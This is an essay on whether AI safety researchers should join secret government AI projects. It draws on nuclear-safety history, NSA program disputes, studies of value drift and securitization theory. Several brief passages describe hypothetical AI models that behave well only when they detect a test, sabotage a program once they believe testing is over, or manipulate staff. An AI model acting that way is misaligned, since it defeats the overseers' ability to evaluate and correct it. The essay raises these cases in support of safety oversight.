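| Pause rules | The first hours of a halt, and the evidence for restarting | Any long pause |
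| A board with binding authority | Briefings for its members | Its existence, powers and membership |
| Audit and risk monitoring | The risk estimates | The auditors' independence |
| Intelligence on rivals and crisis plans | Technical advice on a rival's progress | Diplomacy, and the response to a threat of war |
| Technology to verify treaties | Much of the research | Whether to seek a treaty |
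| A plan for AI that does AI research | A draft of the limits on it | Approval of the plan |

Junior staff would get the most power from the pause rules. Anyone on a technical team who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague. That person would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't manipulate them. Staff might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would have the final say on restarting. The idea comes partly from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Leaders who feared sabotage might let staff only request a pause, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts as a riskier alternative.

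Specialists would also write the safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. The board would vote on one before training began, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model got new permissions. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for AI much more capable than existing models. If that is still true when the project starts, an honest specialist would often have to tell the board that no safety case supports continuing.

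All of this requires someone senior to create the rules first, and Congress would have to give the board its legal authority. Joan could help draft the rules if she were there early enough. She would be less likely to sit on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting its members from CAISI, from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who have tested defense technology, so a career like hers would be one of several relevant backgrounds.

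### Influence without authority

Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, that government actions often result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon and White House official, described in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) how officials also influence decisions by choosing what information reaches the president and how they carry out his orders. If they are right, a mid-level safety specialist could matter by writing the two-page safety memo that a general reads before a meeting, though it would compete for the general's attention with other memos, such as a colleague's on China.

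Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is more encouraging about mid-level officials. Carpenter found that bureau and division chiefs in American agencies between 1862 and 1928 sometimes got politicians to accept policies the politicians had not wanted. These chiefs had a reputation for doing something nobody else could do, and they had allies in many different groups outside government.

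80,000 Hours uses the idea of the policy window in its career advice. John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon thought a proposal had its best chance when officials recognized a problem, a workable solution already existed, and the political mood was favorable. These moments pass quickly, so it helps to have the solution ready.

Secrecy would help Joan in two ways. First, she would have fewer rivals. She would compete with professors, lobbyists and journalists in a public debate about AI, but in a compartment of 40 people she might be the only one who knows that a model can behave well just because it has detected a test. Second, officials can change their minds in private without embarrassment.

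But secrecy would take away the outside allies that Carpenter's officials relied on. If the general rejected Joan's advice, she couldn't publish her result or ask a university colleague to check it. People in another compartment might have found the same fault without her knowing. The general could also end the argument by withdrawing her access. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, since experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive.

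### Peurifoy and the burned circuit boards

Bob Peurifoy joined Sandia in 1952 and later became its leading advocate for weapon safety, according to PBS's *The Accident Report*. Sandia is the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, and Peurifoy's campaign there is a well-documented case of an insider making a dangerous technology safer.

For years, designers did not fully allow for what a fire or plane crash would do to a weapon's electrical parts. Heat could char a circuit board until it conducted electricity, or melt solder so that it reconnected wires. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and by one physicist's account a single switch kept one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding with full force.

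After another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968, the military set stricter limits on the chance of an accidental detonation. Sandia created a nuclear safety department under Bill Stevens, who later wrote a history of the field, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Within about four years the engineers had a solution with three parts:

- The weapon would arm only after receiving an electrical signal so unusual that a fire or lightning strike could not produce it by chance.
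- Barriers called strong links would keep all other electricity away from the detonators.
- Weak links, which the weapon needed in order to fire, would fail in a fire before the strong links did, so the weapon would go dead.

Peurifoy became director of weapon development in September 1973, after 21 years at Sandia. He required the new technology in every new design, and he and Stevens refused to sign releases for new weapons without it. The first bombs with it entered the stockpile in 1976.

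Fixing the older weapons took much longer. Some of Sandia's managers objected that asking for repairs would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes. In 1974 Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, warned the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter and recommended that it refit or retire many of the weapons. The letter caused an uproar, Peurifoy thought, because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem.

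From 1975 to 1990, Stan Spray, a Sandia engineer, showed burned circuit boards to an estimated 5,000 people from outside the laboratory. Most were receptive, but the agencies kept delaying action. The older weapons stayed in service even after two serious accidents in one week of September 1980. In North Dakota, a bomber carrying nuclear missiles caught fire, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. In Arkansas, a missile exploded in its silo and threw out its nine-megaton warhead.

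The breakthrough came in spring 1989, when Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia. Peurifoy, by then a vice president, briefed him for half an hour, and Glenn took the problem to the energy secretary. Peurifoy was also a key source for a series of *Washington Post* articles in spring 1990. That June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took one of the most worrying weapons, the SRAM-A missile, off the bombers on alert. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report to a House committee, described this as a step to reduce the risk of accidents that could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion, and recommended the newer safety features for the whole stockpile.

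It is hard to know how much the second half of this campaign achieved. According to Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, partly by retiring weapons. The end of the Cold War would have led to many of those retirements anyway. President George H. W. Bush took all strategic bombers off alert in September 1991, so withdrawing the SRAM-A early may have made the bombers safer for only 15 months. Peurifoy's larger achievement was probably the new designs, which he got within three years because they needed his approval.

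Peurifoy was also more senior than Joan would be. He spent 39 years at Sandia, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*, and ran weapon development for about ten of them before becoming a vice president in 1983. Spray is a closer match. He had no authority over the weapons and had to rely on his experiments to persuade people. He was very good at this, but someone else had to bring in the senator.

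### Iklé and the locks

Fred Iklé got a faster result from outside the chain of command. He was a researcher at RAND, which was then an Air Force think tank, and had access to secrets but no responsibility for weapons. In a passage reposted in *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that in some cases one airman with access to a weapon could have set it off.

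In October 1958, Fred Iklé proposed in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* that locks be put on the weapons themselves. He also wanted more use of sensors that prevent a warhead from firing until it has gone through the conditions of real use, such as a missile's acceleration. Sandia's engineers developed locks that opened only with a code. Many officers disliked them because a lock that stops a madman could also delay a legitimate order. One Sandia leader recalled being told, in a typical reaction to a demonstration, that he had an interesting solution but the military had no such problem.

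Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supplied the political support. They toured NATO bases in late 1960 and were alarmed at how little stood between allied troops and American bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, less than four years after Iklé's memorandum. Iklé deserves only part of the credit, because other people were studying the same danger.

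The order did not cover every weapon, and officers could still weaken locks they disliked. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the code is a good example of Halperin's point about how officials carry out orders.

Iklé's success is at least as good an argument for advising from outside government as for taking a government post. He needed a clearance to study the problem, but RAND paid him to write about it, and he didn't have to persuade a commander who also reviewed his performance.

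### ThinThread and Trailblazer

A group of specialists at the National Security Agency lost a design dispute even though they had a working prototype. In the late 1990s, Bill Binney, Ed Loomis and Kirk Wiebe built ThinThread, which searched digital communications for links to suspects and discarded most of the rest. They meant it to protect Americans' privacy by encrypting their data. Diane Roark, a Republican staffer on the House Intelligence Committee, helped steer about $3 million to it, according to Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*, a critical account by a former congressional staffer who sued for the records.

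Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that relied on private companies. He signed its charter in March 2000, although the agency didn't expect it to begin operating until 2009, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). In April 2000 he made clear to staff that he would not tolerate them taking objections to Congress. The NSA stopped developing ThinThread three weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

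Hayden's decision to reject ThinThread may have been reasonable given what he knew. He wrote in his memoir that his best technical staff thought it would not scale, and that a trial had produced too many false positives. He also rejected it because lawyers worried that it would collect too much data on Americans, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). But an analyst who had used the prototype told auditors that it gave him intelligence he couldn't get before. Much of the evidence is still secret, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

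Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired in October 2001. A year later they and Roark complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose main source inside the NSA was Thomas Drake, a senior executive. The auditors concluded in December 2004 that the agency's approach might produce a less capable system that took longer and cost significantly more, according to POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*. Many interviewees asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from managers. The NSA rejected two of the recommendations outright.

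The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending most of a $3.8 billion budget, according to the ThinThread team's own account in OpEdNews. The government prosecuted Drake under the Espionage Act, and most of those charges concerned documents connected with his help to the auditors. Prosecutors dropped the felony charges in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

The specialists had technical skill and an ally in Congress, but these were not enough because their opponent ran the agency. Their ally, Roark, was a staffer whose committee chairman did not fully investigate, whereas Glenn was a senator who could go directly to the energy secretary.

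The attacks of 2001 also made the safety problem worse. According to Loomis, managers ordered staff within days to build parts of ThinThread, without its privacy protections, into a warrantless surveillance program. A future crisis could also make leaders less cautious, though supporters of early placement often expect the opposite. After a Chinese breakthrough, leaders might use Joan's model-monitoring tool to speed up training and drop the rule that a person must check what it flags.

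### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The Defense Department has had a kind of AI safety staff since it adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and it calls their work "responsible AI". They deal more with questions such as whether targeting software is reliable and lawful than with whether a model has hidden goals. In 2022 the department set out 64 tasks for them, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*.

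A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible AI posts in the department's central AI office, including one for an ethicist. The office had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of GAO's audit, reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete.

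The Marine Corps told GAO that the department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to improve safety inside a secret program.

The AI office also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief reported directly to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the department put the office under the head of research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). An ethicist in the office would now have one more layer of management between them and the secretary. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, saw the change as a gain and said it sent "strong signals" that AI was a priority, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He may be right that it helped the department adopt AI faster.

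In January 2026 the department redefined responsible AI in its new strategy to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Someone who took a post in 2023 to make military AI more trustworthy could therefore have the same job title but find that part of the work was now to remove an AI company's restrictions.

By late November the department had renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, and its website listed only two officials. Several other senior roles were vacant, according to an anonymous source cited in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). A specialist in another agency who wanted to report a problem might struggle to find the right person to call.

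Not all of this was aimed at safety staff. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025. The department also accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Nine of the ten military services and agencies that GAO surveyed had set up AI oversight bodies or started to.

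There is less public evidence about the intelligence agencies. GAO's survey included the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but not the CIA or the NSA, which would be more likely to work on a secret AGI project.

These officials' influence depended mostly on a policy, and they lost much of that influence when a new secretary changed the policy. Peurifoy's influence was more durable because he controlled something the military needed. Joan would be safer in a job that the project couldn't do without, such as running the tests a model must pass before anyone can use it.

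### Would an AGI project allow it?

Peurifoy and Iklé both had time, technical authority, a powerful sponsor, and accidents or near misses that made the danger hard to dismiss. An AGI project might offer some of these.

**Time** would probably be short. Sixteen years passed between Fowler's letter and the withdrawal of the SRAM-A, and almost four between Iklé's memorandum and Kennedy's order. A project that began in 2029 might finish in less time. But AI developers release new models every few months, while a nuclear weapon stays in service for decades. Joan would have many more chances than Peurifoy to change the next design, and less need to fix the old one.

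**Technical authority** would be harder to establish. Spray could put a burned circuit board on the table, and any general could see that current might flow where it shouldn't. Nobody has an equally convincing way to show that a model has a hidden goal. The closest equivalent might be a demonstration in which the model refuses to sabotage a program during a test, then sabotages it when given evidence that the test is over. An engineer who wanted to continue the project could still argue that the demonstration was artificial.

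**A sponsor** would be hard to find inside a compartment, because Joan couldn't brief a visiting senator unless officials had admitted the senator to it too. The project could solve this by giving its safety staff direct access to its leaders, as Harris and Harris proposed. The staff would also need some power to stop work, which Louis Hempelmann lacked at Los Alamos even though he had the director's trust.

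Accidents are already happening on a small scale. The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted in 2026 did no harm, but they led officials to start designing a reporting system. A series of such incidents could do for alignment what the bomber crashes did for nuclear safety. It would help if Joan had a specific proposal ready each time, as Peurifoy did when Glenn arrived.

These cases don't show how often insiders succeed, because quiet successes and failures both tend to stay secret. Outsiders will probably never hear about a specialist who persuades her program to add a test that catches a dangerous fault, or about one whose managers ignore her and the fault happens to do no damage. The public knows about Peurifoy partly because he talked to reporters, and about ThinThread because its supporters complained and the government prosecuted one of them. Small improvements by mid-level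 staff could be common and still go unnoticed, because they seldom lead to a congressional panel or a trial.

Joan's 70% chance of real influence is reasonable if influence means improving the tests and designs she works on. If it means getting a general to stop a training run he wants to continue, 20% would be easier to defend, unless the rules let her halt the run herself. Using 20% in her original estimate lowers the chance that all four premises hold from 24% to about 7%.

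## Do people who join security agencies for safety reasons keep their aims?

Joining an army or police force seems to change people's personalities only slightly, but it can change their political beliefs, sometimes for decades. There is no known study of AI safety researchers who took jobs in security agencies. The fourth premise of early placement, that recruits will still hold their original aims when it matters, therefore rests on evidence about soldiers, police officers, weapons scientists and people who chose their careers to do good.

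### Four explanations for the same advice

Suppose that in March 2029 Joan advises her general against delaying a training run, which surprises her friends outside government. At least four processes could explain her advice, and her friends would have trouble telling them apart.

Joan may always have worried about China more than her friends realized. People who dislike security work seldom apply for it, and agencies prefer applicants who seem comfortable with it. This is selection at entry rather than value drift, because her aims never changed. It still weakens the case for early placement, since the agency has gained someone who gives much the same advice as its existing staff.

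Joan may privately want the delay but censor herself for fear that the general will stop inviting her to meetings if she objects too often. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department and White House during the Vietnam War, called this the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials kept quiet about the war so that they would still have influence over some later question. Those who did speak up could still be ignored. President Johnson would greet one of them with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and the meeting would carry on as before. Self-censorship is reasonable if Joan gives way on small matters and then fights a dangerous training run, but it counts against early placement if she never uses the influence she is saving.

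Career incentives may change Joan's advice, since she may want a promotion or fear losing her access. This possibility counts most clearly against early placement, because her advice would get worse for reasons unrelated to safety. She can also come to believe what she argues, since it is uncomfortable to argue for something every week without believing it.

Joan may have sincerely changed her mind after reading intelligence showing that a Chinese project is two months behind and has almost no safeguards. If the intelligence is right and a delay would make a disaster more likely, her new view is not a failure, because caution was only a means to safer AI. Her change of mind does count against the plan if it came from hearing one side of the argument for three years.

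Her friends could normally test the last explanation by showing the same evidence to another alignment researcher, but they can't see that evidence if she works in a secret program.

### Personality and values

When Germany had conscription, men who objected to military service could do civilian service instead, which let researchers compare soldiers with similar civilians. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson et al., 2012) found that men who chose the army had already been 0.29 standard deviations less agreeable in high school than those who chose civilian service. They had also been slightly less neurotic and less open to experience.

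*Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had similar personalities beforehand, to separate the effects of service from this selection. Most people become more agreeable in early adulthood. Over about two years, the civilians' agreeableness rose by 0.32 standard deviations and the soldiers' by 0.21, a difference equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The difference remained five years after training. The other traits changed about equally in both groups.

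Even this small effect may not generalize. *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) used a representative German survey and found almost the same difference at entry, 0.33 standard deviations, but no significant difference in how the two groups changed. With only 129 men, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the earlier one.

A larger Swiss study, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn's *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, followed 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians for about a year. It found that soldiers became more extraverted, conscientious and emotionally stable than civilians during 18 weeks of basic training. After training, the groups changed at the same rate. But by one of the assessments, only 288 of the original 1,632 people were still taking part.

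Joan's values, meaning what she thinks is important, matter more than her agreeableness. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues surveyed English police trainees in their second week and again nine months later. At the start, the trainees already cared more about conformity and power than other Britons their age, and less about thinking for themselves. The second survey found no change in these values after nine months of training, which included arrests and work with experienced officers. Only 39 trainees answered both surveys, enough to detect a medium-sized change but not a small one.

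Bardi and colleagues also studied Polish migrants to Britain, whose values changed more, and suggest that values shift when many parts of a person's life change together. If that is right, Joan's values should be fairly safe while she works at an ordinary agency and sees her old friends on weekends. They would be at more risk if the project moved her to a secure site where she lived and worked with the same few hundred people.

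Studies that follow police recruits for longer also find modest changes. *Personality trait change at work* (Alessandri, Perinelli and colleagues, 2020) tracked 416 cadets through three years at a police academy. Agreeableness and conscientiousness each fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation between the first two surveys and then leveled off, while openness rose slightly. The study had no comparison group, so some of this change may have happened without the academy. Oberfield followed one entering group of officers for ten years and found little evidence that the department had radically changed them, or that those who fit in badly were much more likely to leave.

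Recruits may also keep their aims but lose their enthusiasm. *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector* reports that, in surveys, Danish physiotherapy students' motivation to serve the public fell sharply after they started their first job. The researchers interpreted this as a shock. Joan might have a similar experience if she spent her first year waiting for a clearance and doing unclassified tasks.

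### Political beliefs

The evidence for drift is stronger on politics. Goncalves and Tuttle (2024), in *Police Work and Political Identity*, linked American civil service exam records to data on voting and donations to estimate how police work itself affected people's politics. Joining a police force made people more likely to register as Republicans and to donate to Republican campaigns. This study is closer to Joan's situation than most of the research, because the officers were adults who had chosen the job. Its findings are also compatible with Oberfield's, since someone can change parties without changing radically as a person.

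The best evidence that service can change beliefs permanently comes from Argentina, which picked its conscripts by lottery until 1994. Each year, a draw assigned a number to every combination of the last three digits of a man's national ID, and men whose number was above a cutoff had to serve unless exempt. Chance decided who was eligible, so selection at entry can't explain later differences between men above and below the cutoff.

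Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, surveyed 1,133 of these men decades later. Service made men 18 percentage points more likely to accept coups against elected governments, from a base of about 7%, and 17 points more likely to think military service should be compulsory. The effects on personality were smaller, with tolerance, for example, about 7% lower. Only 6% of the men invited took part, though the share of participants who had been eligible for service was close to the share in the population.

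In a second survey of 3,086 Argentine men, *Nation-Building Through Military Service* (Ronconi and Ramos-Toro, 2023) found that service increased national pride and attachment by 0.23 standard deviations but had no clear effect on civic values, such as voting and disapproval of tax evasion. It also found that conscripts took on views of the government they served under. Men who served under a protectionist government later wanted more regulation, and those who served under a pro-market government wanted less. The two surveys' results on tolerance conflict, since service in this one made men more comfortable with neighbors from other groups.

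Research on the end of conscription in Europe suggests that military culture doesn't simply follow the government. In *Military Culture and Institutional Trust*, Bove (2022) found that men in 15 countries who served just before conscription ended trusted institutions less than men who just missed it. In *Serving Countries, Shaping Views*, De Luca, Montalbano and Stillman (2025) compared similar groups in 21 countries and found that former conscripts viewed immigrants more negatively, especially if they had served under a left-wing government.

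Conscripts are mostly teenagers and don't choose to serve, so these effects are probably larger than anything Joan would experience. But the pattern is worrying for early placement, because service barely changes personality but has much more effect on beliefs about force, the nation and the institution. Those beliefs include whether to slow down an AI project during a race with China.

### Learning to talk about weapons

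Two researchers who spent long periods among nuclear weapons specialists described how such a change might happen. Carol Cohn recalled in *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters* that she was one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984. She was appalled by how calmly the speakers discussed nuclear war, and kept asking herself, ["How can they think this way?"] She then accepted an offer to stay on at the university's center for defense technology and arms control.

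*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how learning defense specialists' language, which Cohn called "technostrategic", affected her. The specialists treated her as ignorant when she asked questions in ordinary English, so she learned their terms. "Slick-'ems" and "glick-'ems", for instance, were cruise missiles launched from submarines and from the ground. The terms were quick and fun to say, and they made her feel in control. But they described what happened to weapons, not to people, and the more fluent she became, the harder she found it to express her own values. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

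Joan could have the same problem without anyone trying to persuade her. Suppose she believes that a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests, but her agency's report form has one box for "residual risk" and three permitted answers, so she writes "medium". After filling out 40 of them, she may start to think of hidden goals as a medium risk.

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist, studied scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory for *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Many had come for the interesting physics and good equipment rather than because of strong views about nuclear weapons. They included political liberals and regular churchgoers. Over time they came to share the belief that they were designing weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Gusterson thought secrecy contributed to this. Scientists who couldn't discuss their work at home discussed it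 with one another, and passing a security investigation or taking part in a nuclear test marked them as members of the group.

Neither Cohn nor Gusterson measured anyone's beliefs over time, so their accounts can't show how common such changes are. Cohn is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, since she learned the language and then published a famous criticism of it. But she was a visitor with another career to return to, and she was free to publish.

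### People who choose careers for impact

Most writing about value drift in careers comes from the effective altruism movement. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, a post on the movement's main forum, distinguishes "value drift", a change in a person's motivation, from "lifestyle drift", a change in circumstances that makes it harder to act on that motivation. An example of lifestyle drift is a safety expert who still wants to resign in protest after several years at an agency, but by then has a mortgage and two children.

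The data on whether people keep their aims are poor. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, Joey Savoie counted how many of the people he had met in his first year in the effective altruism movement were still involved about five years later. He judged their involvement himself and left out anyone who had been involved for less than six months. A student thesis, *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, drew on 18 interviews, none with people who had left the movement.

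One attempt to pool the available surveys gave a five-year dropout rate of about 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Even a precise figure would measure whether people stay in the movement rather than whether they keep their aims. Someone can leave and still care about AI safety, or keep answering surveys and attending conferences after they have stopped arguing for caution at work.

### How a small yearly rate adds up

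If a fraction d of recruits lose their original aims each year, the share who still hold them after n years is (1 − d)ⁿ. A five-year loss of 23% is about 5% a year. The table applies this and other rates to people who join in December 2026. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for security agencies.

| Yearly rate of drift | Still hold their aims after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
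|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, then 2% | 86% | 80% | 73% |

The last row may be the most realistic. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* warns against assuming a short-term dropout rate will continue, because someone who has been involved for ten years is probably much less likely to leave than someone who joined last year. Similarly, the Swiss soldiers' personalities changed mainly during basic training.

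Joan gave herself a 70% chance of keeping her aims. If the project starts in January 2029, that implies about a 16% chance of drifting each year, which looks too pessimistic. Using 85% instead would raise her original estimate of success from 24% to 29%. But the surveys count people who lose interest and miss those who keep their aims but stay silent, so she should leave some room for self-censorship and career incentives.

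If the project starts later, a recruit would have more time to become senior, but also more time for her aims to change. If each recruit had a 5% chance a year of losing her original aims, an average of 12 out of 20 would still have them in 2036. The real number could be close to 20 or zero, because people in the same agency read the same reports, and one frightening briefing about China could change all their minds in a week.

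### Safeguards

Supporters of early placement could try several ways to help recruits keep their aims, but none has been tested on people in classified jobs, and secrecy weakens each one.

Friends outside the agency could notice changes in Joan that she misses. An experiment in the Norwegian military suggests how much the people around someone can affect their views. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021), in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, randomly assigned female recruits to some squads and not others. After eight weeks, the share of men who thought mixed teams performed at least as well as single-sex ones was 14 percentage points higher in the squads with women, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

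If attitudes depend this much on daily contact, a monthly dinner with alignment researchers can't fully offset a full-time job among people who worry mainly about China. It may still help. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro found that former conscripts talked more often about the values they had learned in the army, and suggested that this repetition helped those values last. Joan could talk about her original aims at the dinners in the same way. But she can tell her friends only that she no longer favors a pause, not why, so they can't judge whether she changed her mind for good reasons.

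**A written commitment** would let Joan compare her later views with her original ones. Before starting work, she could write down what evidence would make her oppose a training run and what would change her mind. "I will ask for a delay if a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it" is better than "I will put safety first", because she could tell whether she had broken it. Her friends could keep a copy, but they wouldn't see the test results that decide whether it applies. A cleared colleague or inspector general she trusted could check whether she had kept it. There seems to be no direct evidence that such commitments work in agencies, and a rigid one could stop her from learning.

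**Fixed terms** would mainly reduce career incentives. If Joan had a job waiting at an AI company, she would have less reason to please the general. The Norwegian results suggest that some attitudes fade after people leave, although the Argentine results suggest that others last for decades. But a two-year term would end just as people began to trust her, and her replacement would need access to the same compartments.

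**Joining in groups** would give recruits the like-minded colleagues that 80,000 Hours warned they might lack. Five alignment researchers on one team could keep using their own vocabulary and support whoever objected first. The Norwegian experiment is the best evidence for this, because it changed attitudes by changing who was in the squad. But the agency decides where people work, and it could put the five in separate compartments where they couldn't discuss their projects with each other. Security officers might also be suspicious of recruits who arrived together with a shared agenda. And if all five gradually came to see delay as the greater danger, each could take the others' agreement as proof that they had learned something.

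## Does preparing for a government project make one more likely?

One alignment researcher who quietly takes a defense job has almost no effect on whether the government starts an AGI project. A campaign to place hundreds of researchers could have a small effect, mostly through what its organizers say about a race with China. The case for early placement depends on these posts not doing more harm than good, so any such effect weakens that case.

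Critics argue that early placement treats a secret race between governments as certain, although leaders in Washington and Beijing could still choose not to run it. Experts who spend years preparing for the race could have spent them trying to prevent it. Critics also argue that preparing makes the race more likely, because it supplies the government with experts who have security clearances, lets officials claim that responsible people are involved, and spreads the idea that AGI is a weapon one country will get first. Either objection could be right without the other, since early placement could rest on a wrong forecast without making the race more likely.

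### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory behind the second complaint in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, something becomes a security issue only when someone with authority declares that it could destroy something people value, such as their country, and the relevant audience believes it. The audience will then accept measures that ordinary politics would rule out, such as secret budgets or detention without trial.

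Suppose a country builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year on the other side. The neighbor will complain, but nobody expects it to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. The missile gets the more extreme response, despite killing fewer people, because people already think of missiles as a security issue.

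Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to threats to something larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity, and called this macrosecuritization. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, used the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), to ask why states so rarely do enough about threats to human survival. His main cases were the attempt in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control, the ban on biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

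Sears found that the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed about what was in danger. If they thought a technology threatened humanity, they could consider restraining themselves together, but if each thought the danger was a rival getting the technology first, it would see restraint as losing to that rival. He thought this second view was more likely to prevail when the balance of power was unstable, when influential groups at home benefited from that view, and when leaders feared the rival more than the technology.

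The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States still had one. Negotiations on biological weapons did produce a ban in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the humanity-wide view has its own dangers. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, points out that Sears portrays security largely positively, as a way to make politicians take such threats seriously. An international agency that could inspect every large data center would also be an extraordinary measure, and somebody would have to control it.

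Experts can also warn about AI without calling for emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzed 25 statements from government agencies, technical organizations and the media. Some emphasized threats from particular adversaries, which helped justify extraordinary measures. Others described risks that ordinary regulation could reduce. Recruiters for early placement have the same choice. They can tell researchers that the military needs people who can test its AI, or that the country will need them when the race with China begins.

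### The case against *Situational Awareness*

Critics of Aschenbrenner's essay applied Sears's work to it soon after it appeared in 2024. They counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AGI might pose to humanity. The critics accepted that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the free world and was not simply a nationalist. But they thought his advice would have the same effect as a nationalist's, because he urged the United States to build AGI first.

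They argued that a government AGI project would cost so much that a state would pay for it only if its leaders believed national survival depended on it. Someone would have to persuade those leaders, and a widely read essay by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, might help. If so, he was campaigning for the project as well as predicting it.

The critics also thought his argument was circular. He dismissed a pause in AI development because of the race with China, but his case for racing depended on already having ruled one out. They noted that governments had drawn up and negotiated the 1946 atomic plan in about a year, so even short timelines left some room for diplomacy.

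The critics expected AGI to take much longer if governments didn't treat it as a matter of survival, because nobody else could afford it. That part of their argument had weakened by 2026, when private companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Keeping the state out might therefore not delay AGI by much. The critics could still be right that a government project depends on someone making the case for it, even if AGI doesn't.

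Aschenbrenner's essay also had a different purpose from Joan's job. He was trying to change how people thought about AI, while she tests models at her agency, publishes nothing, and isn't trying to persuade anyone outside it.

### Would a rational government race?

People usually reply to the first complaint that a race is unavoidable, even if it is undesirable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is wrong even on the assumptions of people who want to race. It grants that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It then describes three dangers that result from these assumptions.

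An American project could lead to war, because China would see it as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race. If China didn't understand superintelligence, the United States would have no rival to race. China is unlikely to miss a project this large. If China thought it could win, the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

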